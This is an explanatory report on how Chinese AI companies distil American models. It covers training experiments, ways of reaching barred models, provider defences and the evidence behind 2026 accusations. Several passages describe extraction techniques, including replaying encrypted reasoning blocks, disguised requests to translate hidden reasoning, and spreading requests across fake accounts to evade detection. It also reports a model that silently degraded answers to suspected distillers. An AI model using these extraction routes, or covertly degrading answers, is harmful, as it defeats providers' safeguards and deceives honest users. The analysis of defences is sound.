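The project sought o1's reasoning traces as well as its correct answers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference traces make to a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After training on questions and final answers alone, the model solved 3.4 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It solved between 52 and 55 percent after training on traces from Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini. The traces helped much less on MATH, a harder set, raising the score from 11.3 percent to between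 12.1 and 16.3 percent.

American companies know how valuable the traces are, so they hide them or show only a summary. The Llama model learned less from summaries than from full traces, but still a useful amount. Distillers also try to recover the full traces. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) reports that researchers in the Shanghai project prompted o1-mini to expand its own summaries. Allouah and colleagues mention another technique, training a separate model to reconstruct a detailed trace from a summary and an answer. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the original reasoning tokens. But he is talking about models close to the frontier, where a summary that is enough for school arithmetic may be of little use.

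A teacher can also grade answers for reinforcement learning. A program could check R1-Zero's answers, but no simple program can tell whether an essay is persuasive. A developer can instead send the essay to a stronger model with a list of criteria and use the mark as the reward. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude this way. With 16 answers per question, as in R1-Zero's training, 150,000 exchanges would be enough to grade the answers to only 9,375 questions, once each. Lambert calls graders in reinforcement learning "messy", doubts that they add much, and says Chinese laboratories could not afford to use the strongest models for the job. He thinks they probably used the small number of samples to start off an internal model or run a minor experiment.

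If the aim was to get an internal model started, a small number could be more useful than he suggests. A developer can buy grades once, train its own grader on them and then grade as much as it likes. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) tried this on the task of predicting which parts of a text hold readers' attention. Five frontier models scored 10,000 documents, and an open-weight student with 8 billion parameters learned from the scores. It matched the strongest of the five, but a much smaller student, with 150 million parameters, fell clearly short. The task is narrow, and a grader of mathematical proofs may be harder to copy.

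Developers have a reason to use a teacher model to write questions as well as answer them. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts and says that writing them is now often the hardest part. According to AsiaOne, Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, and had then refined and scored the responses. *DistilQwen2.5* (2025), which appears to be the paper AsiaOne covered, describes how the team started with public and in-house collections of instructions and responses, then expanded, rewrote, checked and thinned them out. The students were Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Larger Qwen models served as "white-box" teachers, meaning the trainers could see their internal calculations. The training ran on a single server with eight chips.

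For models that act as agents, the most useful thing to copy is a transcript of a whole task. An agent might read a bug report, open a file, run a test, see it fail, edit the code and run the test again. The transcript records every action and result, and the student learns to predict the teacher's next action from everything before it. A February 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan covers one part of this work, coordinating several agents. GPT-4o wrote coordination plans for programming problems, and the researchers used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise the agents. In early 2026, Interconnects described Claude as an especially valuable teacher of agent skills because no other model quite matched it, but predicted that this advantage would fade within months as alternatives appeared.

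### On-policy distillation

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Suppose it tends to drop a minus sign in the second line of a solution. The teacher rarely makes this slip, so the examples seldom show how to go on after it, and when the student is working alone it has to continue from a position it has hardly seen. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher assesses it token by token. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the rule by which a model chooses what to do next.)

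DeepSeek (2026) used this method for its V4 models. It first trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then distilled them all into one student. The loss was:

loss = Σ w(i) × D(q ‖ p(i)), where D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(k) log [q(k) ÷ p(k)]

Each specialist i has a weight w(i), and p(i) and q are the probabilities given by that specialist and by the student. D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In the Australian example, if the student gives Canberra 60 percent, Sydney 35 percent and Melbourne 5 percent, the divergence from the teacher at T = 1 is about 0.53. Most of the penalty comes from Sydney, which the student rates seven times as likely as the teacher does, so training mainly lowers the probability the student gives Sydney.

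To calculate D, the trainers need the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in a text that the teacher did not write. A version that takes less computation needs only the teacher's probability for the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this version made training erratic and often unstable, so it kept the full set of probabilities. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that leaving out the other tokens' probabilities may do more damage when one model learns from many specialists than when there is a single teacher and the outputs are short.

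DeepSeek could do this because it owned all the teachers. To save memory, it stored each teacher's last internal calculation and rebuilt the probabilities from it when needed, which requires the model's weights. An outsider with a Claude account can't do this, but can send Claude the student's attempts and ask for corrections or scores, which give far less information per token. Answers from an American model could still enter a process like DeepSeek's earlier, among the examples used to fine-tune a specialist. Some of what the specialist learned from them might then pass to the final model.

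The measured gains from on-policy distillation vary widely. *Leaky Students* (2026) reports results for five small models, three of which appear below. Each pair of numbers is the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Student | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.3 → 42.5 | 60.2 → 66.0 | 20.1 → 22.8 |
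| Qwen3-4B | 72.9 → 75.0 | 65.6 → 70.4 | 45.8 → 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.0 → 87.1 | 83.8 → 86.7 | 55.4 → 57.6 |

The mathematics test has only 30 questions, and each model tried each one eight times, so Qwen3-4B's two-point improvement amounts to five more correct answers out of 240. The improvement in programming was small for all five models. The student's size can also affect how much it improves. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), the researchers let a model answer each mathematics problem several times and graded its most common answer. On-policy distillation raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter student from 0.656 to 0.792, but a 0.6-billion-parameter student stayed at 0.40.

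### How much text, and at what cost

In its February 2026 accusation, quoted by Interconnects, Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. An exchange is one request and its answer. Anthropic did not say how long the answers were, so converting these counts into tokens or dollars requires assumptions. The table gives estimates for 3,000 tokens per exchange and for 25,000, the top of the range Interconnects considered. The estimates use a price of $15 per million tokens and exclude the separate charge for input.

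| Exchanges | Tokens at 3,000 each | Cost | Tokens at 25,000 each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 450 million | $6,750 | 3.75 billion | $56,250 |
| 3.4 million | 10.2 billion | $153,000 | 85 billion | $1.3 million |
| 13 million | 39 billion | $585,000 | 325 billion | $4.9 million |

At 3,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to about 0.003 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training. But their number is equal to nearly a fifth of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Main training teaches a model language and general knowledge from enormous quantities of text, whereas fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it how to answer. Lambert says developers use a teacher's answers mostly in fine-tuning and in the stage just before it. The number of examples is therefore a better guide to the exchanges' possible effect than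 their share of tokens.

The count is still a rough guide. DeepSeek may have thrown away most of the answers, as careful distillers do, and some exchanges were gradings that would never have become training examples. In agent work, a single task can take dozens of exchanges. The count also leaves out anything that Anthropic failed to detect and anything that came from other American models. Interconnects judged that 150,000 samples would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That seems right for the model as a whole, but a small set can matter for one skill. The Shanghai team noticeably changed the behaviour of a 72-billion-parameter model using 10,750 examples, about a fourteenth as many.

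MiniMax's figure is large by any of these measures. Even at the shorter length, 39 billion tokens is about twice the size of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model whose developers published the details. According to Interconnects, the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges together could meaningfully improve a model. At $585,000, the answers would have cost about twice the $294,000 DeepSeek reported for R1's reasoning training. The true cost could be much higher, because agents resend a long history with each request and that input is also charged, or much lower, because buyers may have found access below the list price. Either way, the cost is small compared with what MiniMax raised on the stock market.

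### What students gain and what they miss

The Shanghai project's best-known result is that its student beat o1-preview on AIME, solving 13 of the 30 problems compared with o1-preview's 12. A difference of one problem is too small to mean much, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out that the teacher was actually o1-mini, which solved 21. The student had come close to a weaker relative of its teacher and was still far behind the teacher itself. (This was the Qwen2.5-Math-72B model, not the one trained on the 10,750 examples.)

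The tests of the second model show more about what examples can teach. Three experts marked its answers to 100 general questions, many of which involved planning. Its average score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the questions and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other, although all the training examples were mathematical. Its knowledge of facts did not improve. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 10.6 percent before the training and 10.4 percent after, and on a set of Chinese general-knowledge questions it fell from 69.1 to 62.7 percent. Huang and colleagues attributed this largely to the longer reasoning, in which the model sometimes simulated using a search engine and made up the results. The training taught the model to work through a question at length, which helps with planning but does not supply facts it never learned.

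A student's size also limits what it can learn from a teacher. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used a teacher that calls a model several times for each problem and branches into different attempts. The teacher generally improved as it made more calls. A student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear improvement when trained on the better transcripts, and neither longer training nor adjusting more of its parameters closed the gap. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. Huang and colleagues had argued that a distilled model can never truly surpass its teacher, which may be true of a student that only imitates. But a student also has its own earlier training, and it may learn from correct answers as well as from the teacher.

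The strongest available model is often not the best teacher. Lambert reports that developers of the leading open fine-tuning sets have struggled to switch to the newest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Allouah and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their Llama student reached about 55 percent on GSM8K after training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini. In a separate experiment, it reached 58 percent with traces from an open DeepSeek model of only 7 billion parameters, which itself solved 87 percent of the problems. Other differences between the two runs may have affected the three-point gap, but the American model evidently had no great advantage as a teacher of school arithmetic. A likely reason is that a very strong model writes in a way that a weak one cannot follow, for instance by skipping steps the student needs to see.

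Stronger teachers help in some settings. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) studies distillation in particle physics, where networks identify the kind of particle that produced a spray of debris in a collider. All 30 distilled students improved on the main measures. The average gain in rejecting false signals was 9 percent with the weakest teacher and 40 percent with the strongest. But these students learned from the teachers' probabilities, as in the 2015 method, and chose among only a few categories. They didn't have to imitate thousands of words of another model's reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about distilling Claude through an API.

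Much of a modern reasoning model's ability also comes from reinforcement learning, where another model's text is of little use because the student has to produce its own answers. Interconnects notes that producing them takes up most of the computing. Beren, a blogger at the AI company Zyphra, which itself distils other companies' models, describes distilled data as a "cold start" that gives reinforcement learning some first successes to build on. R1-Zero learned without this help, though less efficiently. A developer that uses distilled data still has to build varied practice tasks, write checks that the model can't cheat and find the chips to run the training.

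## How barred users reach American models and how companies try to stop them

Chinese AI companies that want an American model's answers must first get around the rules on who may be a customer. Programmers in China who only want a bug fixed face the same rules, and the two groups often get around them in the same ways.

### The routes

The simplest route is an office abroad. A subsidiary in Singapore opens a business account, and staff in China log in through the company's own network. Anthropic's ownership rule has forbidden this since September 2025, but the practice breaks no American or Chinese law, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation. Anthropic can't tell from the traffic who owns the customer, and it collects its usual fees until it finds out.

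Some subsidiaries buy Claude through a cloud platform such as Microsoft's Azure. The same rule applies, but the cloud company signs up the customer and earns money on the sale, so Anthropic relies on it to identify the customer. The joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory also lists aggregators, which sell many developers' models through one connection. They automatically obscure user details, which makes a distiller harder to trace.

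Anyone without a foreign office can pay a transfer station to relay requests through accounts it holds in supported countries. Anthropic prohibits both using Claude from China and helping others to do so. OpenAI has required anyone who sells direct access to its models to pass a review since 20 November 2026, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). A company that only builds an OpenAI model into its own app does not need approval.

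Resellers are hard to shut down because they have so many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls their networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one the company bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Distillers spread their requests across many false accounts, either directly or through resellers, to get around the limits on each account and avoid drawing attention to a single heavy user. Anthropic counted about 24,000 such accounts behind the three campaigns it reported in February 2026. Their creators most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. False accounts break the terms of service, but they are easy to replace, and closing those programmes would mainly hurt the students and researchers they serve.

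Subscriptions have a flat monthly fee, so a team that gains access by sharing one premium subscription also pays much less per answer than it would through the API. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of buying subscriptions in bulk to get this lower price. American providers forbid customers to share personal accounts, but sharing can be hard to detect because three occasional programmers can produce much the same traffic as one busy programmer.

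A distiller may not need an account if it can buy other people's conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this an "elusive vector". A transfer station is well placed to sell them, because every request and answer passes through its servers, and it would then earn money twice from the same customer. OpenAI's November policy forbids people to collect training data from its models for someone else, even if they train nothing themselves. The buyer, however, may never have agreed to any American company's terms. The model's provider also has no suspicious traffic to detect, since the questions came from real customers with real problems. There is little public evidence of this trade's size.

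### Staff at Ant and ByteDance

The Financial Times investigation described two large companies whose staff used Claude despite the ban. People familiar with the matter said that Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, had given employees corporate accounts, accessible through an intranet connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance did not provide access, but five of its employees said that in 2026 it began letting engineers claim personal Claude subscriptions as expenses, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. The engineers connected through virtual private networks.

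If these accounts are right, Ant arranged the access itself, while ByteDance left the workaround to its engineers and paid for the access afterwards. The two summaries of the investigation contain no accusation that either company trained on Claude's answers. The tools included Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which engineers would obviously want for everyday work.

Organised collection is easier to recognise across many prompts than in a single one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any business might send this once, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

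Ordinary use and distillation can still overlap. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development as well as for distillation. A company that develops coding agents would also want to train them on transcripts of its engineers fixing bugs with Claude Code. If it saved those transcripts and trained on them a year later, its ordinary use would become distillation without any change that Anthropic could see.

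### Checking customers and comparing accounts

Anthropic looks for signs that a customer is in China, such as the time zone on the user's computer. It has reportedly also asked for identity documents from accounts it finds suspicious, and it tightened verification for its education, research and start-up programmes. These checks work against careless users and companies that trade under their own names, but they are much weaker against resellers that can supply a real person's documents or staff who buy accounts under aliases, as DeepSeek's staff allegedly did.

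The checks also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A customer has to trust an AI company with a passport to keep a subscription. A computer's clock time is a rough guide to its location, because China shares its time with Singapore, Malaysia and Western Australia. The named time-zone setting is more specific, but any user can change it.

Providers therefore also compare accounts. Shared payment methods, matching internet addresses and synchronized requests can link accounts that look unrelated. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and volumes that only a large business would normally need. OpenAI bans linked accounts as a group. 日本時事新聞 reported that by November 2026, after a large increase over the summer, OpenAI was removing between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts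 a week.

This method is good at finding large, repetitive campaigns, but a patient distiller can stay below the thresholds by varying the prompts and spreading them over several providers. The advisory describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Some honest work also resembles a campaign. A school-software company may ask a model to grade thousands of essays with the same instructions, and a university team may collect step-by-step answers to study how models go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes asking for reasoning, grading answers and generating practice data as common distillation methods, but warns that all of them also have benign uses.

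### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can give all its customers less to copy instead of trying to identify every distiller. OpenAI shows only a summary of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's API returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

Both companies have compared training on full traces with training on summaries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 for a Chinese financial news site, says that a student model Anthropic trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on coding and defensive security work by a model of GPT-6 Astra's class, one using full traces and the other using summaries, then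 gave both a short course of reinforcement learning. It tested them on two measures of hacking ability, with different limits on how long they could reason.

| Test, stage and limit on reasoning | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
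| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full traces worked better when the student had a generous token limit. Under the tight limit, training on summaries worked better, perhaps because the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 points to 7.8. Summaries therefore make distillation less effective, but a student can still learn a lot from them, particularly if its developer has enough chips to do its own reinforcement learning.

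When companies hide a model's reasoning to prevent distillation, honest customers lose a way to check what they bought. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. He says the reasoning isn't always reliable but often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a user who can't read it may notice only after the agent has deleted something. A summary can give some warning, though it may omit the step that mattered.

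### Anthropic's October changes

Hiding a model's reasoning works only if users can't get the model to reveal it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July. The operators carried encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 such requests, a count of attempts whether or not they succeeded.

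Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how the company counters this technique. The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same messages, tools and standing instructions that produced it. If any of them has changed, the API returns an error or, if the customer chooses, removes the block and has Claude answer without it. Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. Older accounts remain exempt on Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a distiller with an old account can avoid the check on those models. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account. On some models, a thinking block works only for the account that created it or a linked account, so distillers can't simply move their saved conversations to a new account after a ban.

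Many honest developers also edit earlier messages. Their software may shorten a long conversation to save money, or give the agent a new tool halfway through. They now have to rewrite that software or let Claude lose its earlier reasoning, and losing it can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools. People who use Claude through its apps or Claude Code don't need to change anything.

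Preserved thinking can't stop someone from asking Claude to write out its reasoning on the current question. To block such requests, Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. In October it said that a two-stage classifier blocked both direct requests and disguised ones, such as a request to translate the earlier reasoning into another language, with a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent. Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but honest customers also pay when a false alarm blocks their requests.

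Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that its new methods have reduced the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This is measured by the number of reasoning tokens they extract, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so its figures would overstate the fall if some distillers had moved to a method it has not yet noticed. The measure also excludes ordinary answers, which distillers can still collect.

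OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2 and tested its defences against six AI attackers that had only the information an outside user would have and changed tactics as they went. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports that the attackers extracted reasoning from earlier questions in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. This is better evidence than a count of real attacks, because OpenAI knew about every attempt. However, the model and the safeguards changed together, and human distillers may find tricks that the AI attackers did not. OpenAI also gave no rate of false alarms, as 日本時事新聞 noted, and a classifier that refused nearly everything would score well on this test too.

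### How many honest customers a detector flags

Because nearly all customers are honest, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent can flag many of them wrongly. Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Each month its detector catches 95 percent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the honest ones. It flags 950 distillers' accounts and 999 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers.

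Anthropic's rate applies to requests, not accounts, and an account can send a great many requests. If p is the chance of a false alarm on one request and n is the number of requests, an honest account has the following chance of at least one false alarm:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The next table uses p = 0.1 percent and the same 999,000 honest accounts. It assumes that each account sends the same number of requests in a month and that the errors are independent.

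| Requests per account | Chance of a false alarm | Honest accounts flagged at least once | Flagged five times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | about 9,900 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | about 95,000 | fewer than 1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | about 632,000 | about 3,600 |

A provider that banned accounts after a single alarm would lose a large share of its customers. Waiting for five alarms would spare almost all honest light users, but among heavy users it would still ban several times as many honest accounts as there are distillers. Real errors also aren't independent, because the essay-grading company and the university team might set off alarms every day while most customers never would.

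Anthropic's true rate may be well below its ceiling, and blocking one request does much less harm than closing an account. It is therefore sensible to use a classifier to block individual requests and flag accounts for review. Banning an account requires further evidence, such as a payment card shared with 300 other accounts.

### Altered answers

A banned distiller knows that the provider has detected it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies instead "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the answers less valuable as training data. A distiller that missed the change would waste its money and might damage its own model.

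Careful distillers check their data, however. A program can discard wrong answers in mathematics and code, and the agencies report that Chinese companies have sophisticated ways to evaluate answers and detect such countermeasures. Altered answers are more likely to get through where programs can't check quality, as in legal advice or essays, but honest customers would also have trouble detecting them there.

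When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it weakened its answers to suspected distillers openly. The older Opus 4.8 answered any request that the classifiers flagged as distillation, and the user received a notice, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports. But for requests about building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or training systems, Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and many researchers were angry. On 11 June Anthropic announced that it would make these safeguards visible too, and it apologised for making "the wrong trade-off". (WinBuzzer (2026) reported that the hidden changes applied to suspected distillation, but the system card, Anthropic's technical description of the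 model, lists distillation among the cases with visible safeguards.)

The agencies published their recommendation three months later. It carries the same risk to honest users, who can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. In the example above, 999 innocent customers a month would receive subtly worse code or advice and might act on it. A researcher comparing models could publish wrong results. Those harms are hard to justify unless the provider has strong evidence against an account, in which case it could close the account instead.

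### Sharing between companies

Providers that share information may easily spot a campaign that one of them would miss alone. A reseller with 600 accounts might keep 200 each with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with too little traffic at each to attract attention. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies spread their operations to avoid detection in this way, and recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Some of its February accusations relied partly on information from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI also shares clues about methods.

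Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023. Its February brief gives members and outsiders common terms for distillation methods and the abilities that distillers want most. These terms help a company recognise a tactic, but to ban a particular network it needs current details such as internet addresses, payment patterns and account names.

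Every company has a commercial reason to leave enforcement to the others. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away, and acknowledged that doing nothing would have been easier. A competitor with weaker defences could have earned that money. Anthropic argues that its efforts may achieve little if distillers can move to a less protected model.

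It is unclear how far antitrust law allows the companies to cooperate. They compete for the same customers, and the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A list of internet addresses used by a false-account network fits that description fairly well. But distillers usually pay for access and violate a contract rather than breach a computer's security, so it is less clear that information about them counts as information about a cyber threat.

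An agreement among all three companies to refuse the same resellers would be riskier, because it could look like a boycott that also protects their prices. It could harm honest customers too, since a business listed by mistake would lose access to every leading American model at once. It is safer for each company to receive the technical details and decide for itself whether to close the account.

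## The accusations against named companies and their evidence

American companies based their 2026 accusations mainly on the records they keep to catch distillers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported distillation campaigns in February. The NSA, CISA and FBI issued the joint advisory on 8 September, and Anthropic published a second, much longer account two days later. Outsiders can't inspect the records, but they can check some of the accusations against release dates, licences and the Chinese models themselves.

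### The February disclosures

In the memo it sent to the House select committee on 12 February, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. This was firmer than the January 2025 allegation, which left open who the account holders worked for. But OpenAI released no account records, and it declined to comment on the memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

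Google published a threat report on the same day, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to the committee. The report described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, as Lawfare noted, but Google named no company. The case shows that someone tried to distil Gemini, but it doesn't support the accusations against any Chinese firm.

Anthropic made the strongest accusations. On 23 February it named three companies that it said had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified each company with "high confidence".

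| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, politically safe answers | Request metadata, traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision; later, reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
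| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its published product plans |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This produces a plausible reconstruction, which may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used. Other prompts asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects, but this is a guess based on the wording of the requests.

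Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary business might also upgrade quickly, but it would seldom do so across many false accounts.

Anthropic did not publish the metadata or explain what it contained, so nobody outside the company can repeat the identification. It is still hard to think of an innocent explanation for the Moonshot case, because an impostor would have had to pay for 3.4 million exchanges while planting details of Moonshot's senior staff. The match with MiniMax's product plans would be weak evidence on its own, since AI companies release models every few months, so almost any burst of traffic will precede a launch. Anthropic used it only to confirm what the other signs suggested.

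### Anthropic's September report

By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them. The last column below shows each count divided by the number of days the campaign lasted, assuming that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran through all of May, June and July.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
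|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi, the phone maker | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In July, DeepSeek sent more than five times as many requests each day as Anthropic had counted for DeepSeek's whole campaign in February. Either DeepSeek greatly increased its activity or Anthropic had missed most of the earlier requests, and the two reports don't show which.

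These counts are a poor measure of training data, because the companies also used Claude for several other purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected customers who used its models through coding tools. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba's campaign most resembles ordinary distillation. A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba converted the transcripts into fine-tuning data.

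Moonshot customers who saved answers from Kimi's paid service in that period could check part of this by putting the same questions to a downloaded copy of the same Kimi model. If the saved answers consistently read like Claude's and the local ones did not, that would support Anthropic's account without access to its logs.

The remaining two cases involve resellers. Anthropic says SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for facial recognition, trained on conversations bought from data vendors. It also says MiniMax set up its own transfer station through a shell company. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest conversations, partly because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's. That inference is weak, because any transfer station would concentrate on models its customers can't buy directly, and they can buy MiniMax's models from MiniMax.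 The hidden ownership is more suspicious, if Anthropic is right about it.

### Who asked and what was trained

A provider's log normally records the account, the time, the request and the answer. Comparing the records of enough accounts can provide good evidence of who was asking, and the content of the requests often shows why. But the log doesn't record what the recipient did with the answer. They might have trained a model on it, rejected it as poor, used it to test another model or just read it.

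Coding agents are an important exception. When engineers ask Claude to write or repair their training software, they send it the code, which may state which data goes into which model. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic may have watched some of the training happen. Similar evidence may be the basis for Anthropic's claim that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, because Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal development systems. But Anthropic does not say so, and it does not otherwise explain how it linked the requests to those three models.

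Even a log of a training run would not be enough to determine how much the Claude answers improved the released model. Only the Chinese company could find that out, by training the model again without those answers and comparing the two versions.

### The joint advisory

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, including xAI's Grok. The detail that Z.AI allegedly used a Claude model comes from CyberInsider's report on the advisory.

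| Company | Period given | American models listed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, 4o, "4 Mini", "4 Nano" and 5; Grok 4 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, 4o, 4o mini, 5, 5 Codex and 5 Pro; gpt-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image; Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 |
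| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4 and Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro |
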